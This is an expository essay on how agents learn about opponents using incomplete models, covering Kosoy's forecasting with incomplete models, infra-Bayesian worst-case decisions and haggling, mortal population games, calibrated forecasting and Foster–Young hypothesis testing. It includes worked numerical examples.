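A reflective oracle gives each agent a complete and correct hypothesis about the others, but only if they all consult the same oracle. An agent could instead use a hypothesis that contains one rule about its opponent and leaves everything else open. For example, it might notice that its opponent never shows heads three times in a row, or always switches sides after a loss, even if it can't predict every move.

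### Rules that cover part of a sequence

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents a hypothesis that specifies only a rule as the set of all probability distributions that obey the rule. For example, the rule might be that every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the one before, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The set then includes a distribution whose odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips, another whose odd-numbered bits are all 1, and others whose odd-numbered bits no program could generate. The hypothesis gives none of these distributions more weight than the rest. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known probabilities. The set is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members, because anyone who thinks two distributions possible should also accept that a coin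 flip may have chosen between them.

Several incomplete models can be true of the same data. One of Kosoy's examples requires each of three symbols to have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This holds for any process observed through a sensor that shows a random symbol 30% of the time.

The repeated bits are easy to spot, but Solomonoff's prior M can miss them. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, settled a question that had been open for six years by constructing a sequence on which M fails. They use M's own predictions to choose the odd-numbered bits, so that M gives the correct bit a probability well below 1 at infinitely many even positions. They also prove that M succeeds if one rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. M therefore fails because it keeps giving some probability to the sequence ending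 at that point, not because it favours the wrong bit. That probability comes from programs in the prior that stop producing output.

Kosoy's own forecaster works like a betting market whose prices are the forecasts. For each incomplete model on a list, there are gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts violate it. A fixed-point theorem related to Kakutani's provides prices at which the gamblers together can't make a net profit, so each one's winnings stay below some limit. In the example, a gambler might pay the market price for a ticket worth 1 if the next even bit repeats the one before. Whenever the price is 0.9 or less, the gambler gains at least 0.1. If the gambler can win at most 10 in total, the price can be that low at most 100 times.

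Kosoy proves that the forecasts almost surely approach every true model on the list, even if an adversary chooses the data after seeing the forecasts. This guarantee is weaker than the merging that a grain of truth provides, because the forecasts become reliable only over a horizon the designer chooses, not over the whole future. They also need not be accurate about the odd bits.

### The oracle's predictor learns such rules too

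Kosoy constructs a forecaster for a particular list of models. Kusum proved in 2026 that the dominant predictor for the reflective class also learns a large family of incomplete models, though it was not designed to. Each model sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, and a program must be able to compute both bounds from the history. For the repeated bits, both bounds equal the previous bit at even positions, while at odd positions the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1. The data can come from any source that stays within the bounds, even one that no program with the oracle could imitate.

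The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself:

1. Wherever a forecast lies outside the bounds, replace it with the nearest bound.
2. A program can calculate the corrected forecasts from the original ones, so by the closure property they reduce the total logarithmic loss by at most (k + C) ln 2, where k is now the length in bits of a program for the bounds.
3. The true probability lies within the bounds, so moving a forecast by a distance d reduces the expected loss by at least 2d².
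4. The expected sum of all the squared distances is therefore at most (k + C) ln 2 / 2.

If k + C is 100, the forecasts are more than 0.1 outside the bounds at most about 3,470 times on average. The limit is much tighter for the repeated bits, because the corrected forecasts are always right at even positions. Whatever the odd bits are, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times. Solomonoff's prior fails at step 2 because its corrected forecasts can lie outside the class it dominates.

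This partly answers the objection that players have to share an oracle. For example, one player in a game might always show heads after a loss but otherwise follow an oracle of its own. A predictor that has a different oracle and sees both players' moves as one sequence still learns the rule about losses. It may never learn to predict the player's other moves, and it still needs an oracle itself. Kusum's models are also narrower than Kosoy's, because they can restrict only the probability of the next bit or, in an extension, of an event within a fixed number of bits.

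### Choosing by the worst case

An action can have a different expected payoff under each distribution in a set. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, judges an action by the lowest of these payoffs. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* calls whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

The worst-case rule is older than infra-Bayesianism, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates it with urns. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the ball drawn is red. If an urn has equal numbers of red and black balls, both a Bayesian and a worst-case agent would pay up to $50 for the ticket. A Bayesian who doesn't know the proportion in a second urn, and has no reason to favour either colour, would pay up to $50 there too, but many people prefer the first urn. A worst-case agent that knows only that between 30% and 60% of the balls are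 red would pay at most $30 for a ticket on red and $40 for a ticket on black.

In matching pennies, a matcher that knows nothing about its opponent can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by flipping a fair coin. If it learns that the opponent always shows heads with probability at least 0.6, it can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.6 by showing heads.

An infra-Bayesian agent gives prior weights to many incomplete hypotheses and averages their worst cases. If one of them is true and the agent can test its hypotheses without doing irreversible damage, then under suitable conditions on the class of hypotheses, a patient agent eventually gets at least about as much as the true one guarantees. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that this guarantee is an easier target than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. If the opponent in the example shows heads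 in four rounds out of five by some complicated rule, always showing heads earns 0.8, more than the guarantee. A Bayesian with the full rule in its prior would learn to win every round.

### What the agent has to remember

Updating is harder than under Bayes' rule. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. One pays 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. The other always pays 0.5 when the coin lands tails, but when it lands heads it pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly right. That leaves the reply to heads:

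| Reply to heads | Expected payoff in the first environment | Expected payoff in the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the coin lands, the agent should plan to say "tails" either way. But if it sees heads and considers only what can still happen, either reply yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent and might abandon its plan. To stick to the plan, it must remember what it would have received if the coin had landed tails, which contributes 0.5 to its expected payoff in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore store such an amount alongside each distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements agents of this kind for finite problems.

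Murphy can also stand in for a predictor. Suppose Newcomb's problem has two possible environments. In one, the prediction is that the agent takes one box, and the opaque box is full. In the other, the prediction is that the agent takes both, and the opaque box is empty. An agent that defies the prediction gets an infinite reward, so Murphy always picks the environment whose prediction is correct. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box without simulating anyone. Diffractor and Vanessa call this the "Nirvana trick", and one of them later wrote that it follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

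### Too much caution

In the coordination game where two players each get 2 if both choose Y and 1 if both choose X, an agent that knows nothing about the other can guarantee itself an expected payoff of only 2/3. It does so by choosing Y a third of the time, even though Y may seem the obvious choice.

Unlikely disasters cause a similar problem. Suppose a hypothesis leaves open whether a meteor will strike tomorrow. Going to work is worth 1 if there is no meteor and 0 if there is, while saying goodbye to one's family is worth 0.2 if there is no meteor and 0.1 if there is. The worst case always includes the meteor, so the agent says goodbye every day. If the meteor were a separate hypothesis with a weight of 0.01, the agent would go to work, since work would be worth 0.99 on average and saying goodbye about 0.2. The agent's caution therefore depends on which uncertainties its designer expresses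 as weights and which as sets. I know of no convincing general rule for dividing them, and a designer who could put sensible weights on everything wouldn't need the sets.

### Haggling in repeated games

An infra-Bayesian agent in a repeated game can always fall back on the hypothesis that the other player may do anything. By learning theory, it then gets at least the payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does. By the folk theorem, when two players are patient, any achievable pair of average payoffs above these guarantees is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. So the agents' payoffs look like those of an equilibrium, but this is disappointing, because an agent can achieve it by learning the rules of the game and nothing about its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent is guaranteed only the payoff of 1 that comes from mutual defection.

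*Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes a more ambitious algorithm. Its hypotheses are small machines that specify which moves the other player might make in each state, without probabilities. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It discards every hypothesis that the play so far contradicts.
2. From the rest, it picks out those that guarantee the highest payoff, and draws one of them according to its prior.
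3. It plays the best strategy for that hypothesis until some move refutes it, then starts again.

The agent is pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves open but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents start by defecting, since the most attractive hypothesis is that the other always cooperates. Both soon see this refuted and try hypotheses under which they would get a slightly lower payoff. Some of these are "passwords", under which the other player cooperates once the agent has made a particular sequence of moves. If two agents finish their passwords at the right time, they can start cooperating and never see a reason to stop. An agent whose prior contains fewer hypotheses with high payoffs lowers its demands sooner and tends to get a worse deal.

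The post proves that an agent using this algorithm gets at least what any true hypothesis in its finite list guarantees, in the limit as the agent becomes more patient. The post only conjectures its more interesting claim, that two such agents usually end up close to an outcome where neither could gain without the other losing. The agents don't need a shared prior or an oracle. But every hypothesis must allow the agent to recover from its experiments, which excludes the grim trigger. Leaving out probabilities also weakens the result in matching pennies, where the hypothesis that anything may happen guarantees a deterministic player nothing.

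### Populations in which players die

Repeated games are hard partly because each player's moves affect what its opponent does later. Researchers on infra-Bayesianism have also studied a setting without this complication, the mortal population game. Each role in the game has a very large population of players. In every round, players meet random opponents from the other populations and play once. Each player then dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newborn with no memories takes its place. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the players have survived at least 100 rounds.

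For any learning rules the players use, a fixed-point theorem shows that some distribution of memories in the populations stays the same from round to round. In this state, a player faces the same odds every round, whatever it did before, as if its opponents' moves were flips of a coin with a fixed bias. The simple prior that kept two players from ever meeting is therefore correct here. If the players' rules learn to respond well to such a coin, the average play in each population approaches a Nash equilibrium of the single game as γ approaches 1, because nearly all players are then old enough to have learned.

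The theorem doesn't show that populations ever reach such a state. It also applies to Bayesian learners and to much simpler ones, so it doesn't show that infra-Bayesian agents have an advantage. Players almost never meet the same opponent again, so they can't reward or punish one another, which removes much of the difficulty of mutual prediction.

### Forecasts that are right on average

Other learners use no prior. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the rounds in which it gives heads a probability near p, the share of heads approaches p. Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. If an opponent alternates between heads and tails, a constant forecast of 1/2 is calibrated.

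A contrarian that always makes the move the forecaster considers less likely can keep any deterministic forecaster from being calibrated. But in the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated against any opponent if it randomises its forecasts, for example between 0.49 and 0.51, so that the opponent can't know the exact forecast before moving.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that if all players best respond to calibrated forecasts of the next move, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. In the rounds where a player chose heads, for example, its forecasts were right on average, so heads was a best response to the mix of moves the others actually made. If someone picked a past round at random and privately told each player its own move in that round, no player would expect to gain by changing it, which is the condition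 for a correlated equilibrium.

Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, under a version of the definition that gives only partial weight to forecasts near the edge of a range. This version is too weak for Foster and Vohra's conclusion. The two players who never met satisfied it but still lost every round, because their forecasts stayed close to 1/2, where the best response changes abruptly.

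Calibrated players need no hypothesis about their opponents, but they don't plan ahead. They respond to their opponents' predicted next move as if their own choice had no effect on later ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma they always defect and get 1, whereas patient Bayesians with suitable priors over grim triggers get 3. The set of correlated equilibria is also larger than the set of Nash equilibria, and calibration doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the players approach.

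### Testing one hypothesis at a time

In 2003 Foster and Young, who had proved one of the impossibility theorems, described learners that do approach Nash equilibria. Each player holds a single hypothesis about the other's strategy, which may depend on a limited number of past rounds. The player chooses a nearly best response to that hypothesis, with a little randomness. Occasionally it collects a long sample of play and compares the observed frequencies of actions with those its hypothesis predicts. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it drops the hypothesis and draws a new one at random from all the strategies it considers.

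If both players' hypotheses are nearly right, each player responds almost optimally to the other's actual strategy, so they are close to an equilibrium and their hypotheses rarely fail the tests. If a hypothesis is clearly wrong about play, the player who holds it eventually rejects it and searches for another. With suitable settings, the players spend all but a small fraction of the time near an equilibrium of the repeated game. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which assumes exact best responses.

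The search can take extremely long. In a game where two players each have two actions, a strategy that remembers one round consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of previous moves. If all four of each player's randomly drawn probabilities must land within ranges 0.1 wide, each joint attempt has a one in 100 million chance of success. A Bayesian would use the evidence to choose its next hypothesis, but these players discard most of it. They also keep leaving equilibria, because even a true hypothesis occasionally fails a test by chance.

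Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, asks why anyone would adopt such a rule. He considers rules that use a player's own payoffs and everyone's past moves but not the other players' payoffs, and that lead to equilibrium whenever a game has one without randomisation. He shows that a player can do better by misleading an opponent who follows such a rule. In this game, the first player's payoff comes first:

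| | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays up** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **First plays down** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Up is always better for the first player, so the only equilibrium is up and right, which pays 13 each. If the first player's payoffs for down become 17 and 14, down is always better, and the only equilibrium is down and left. The second player's payoffs are the same in both games, so its rule works the same way in both. If the first player behaves in the original game as it would in the changed one, the second player learns to play left. The first player then gets 15 and the second gets 7, instead of 13 each.

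Schipper extends the result to rules that lead to correlated equilibria. Bayesians can be taught this way too. For example, a firm that always chose high effort could profit from its customers' beliefs. But a Bayesian whose prior contained the other player's learning rule could work out how to exploit it, while a learner that only follows its own rule would never try to.
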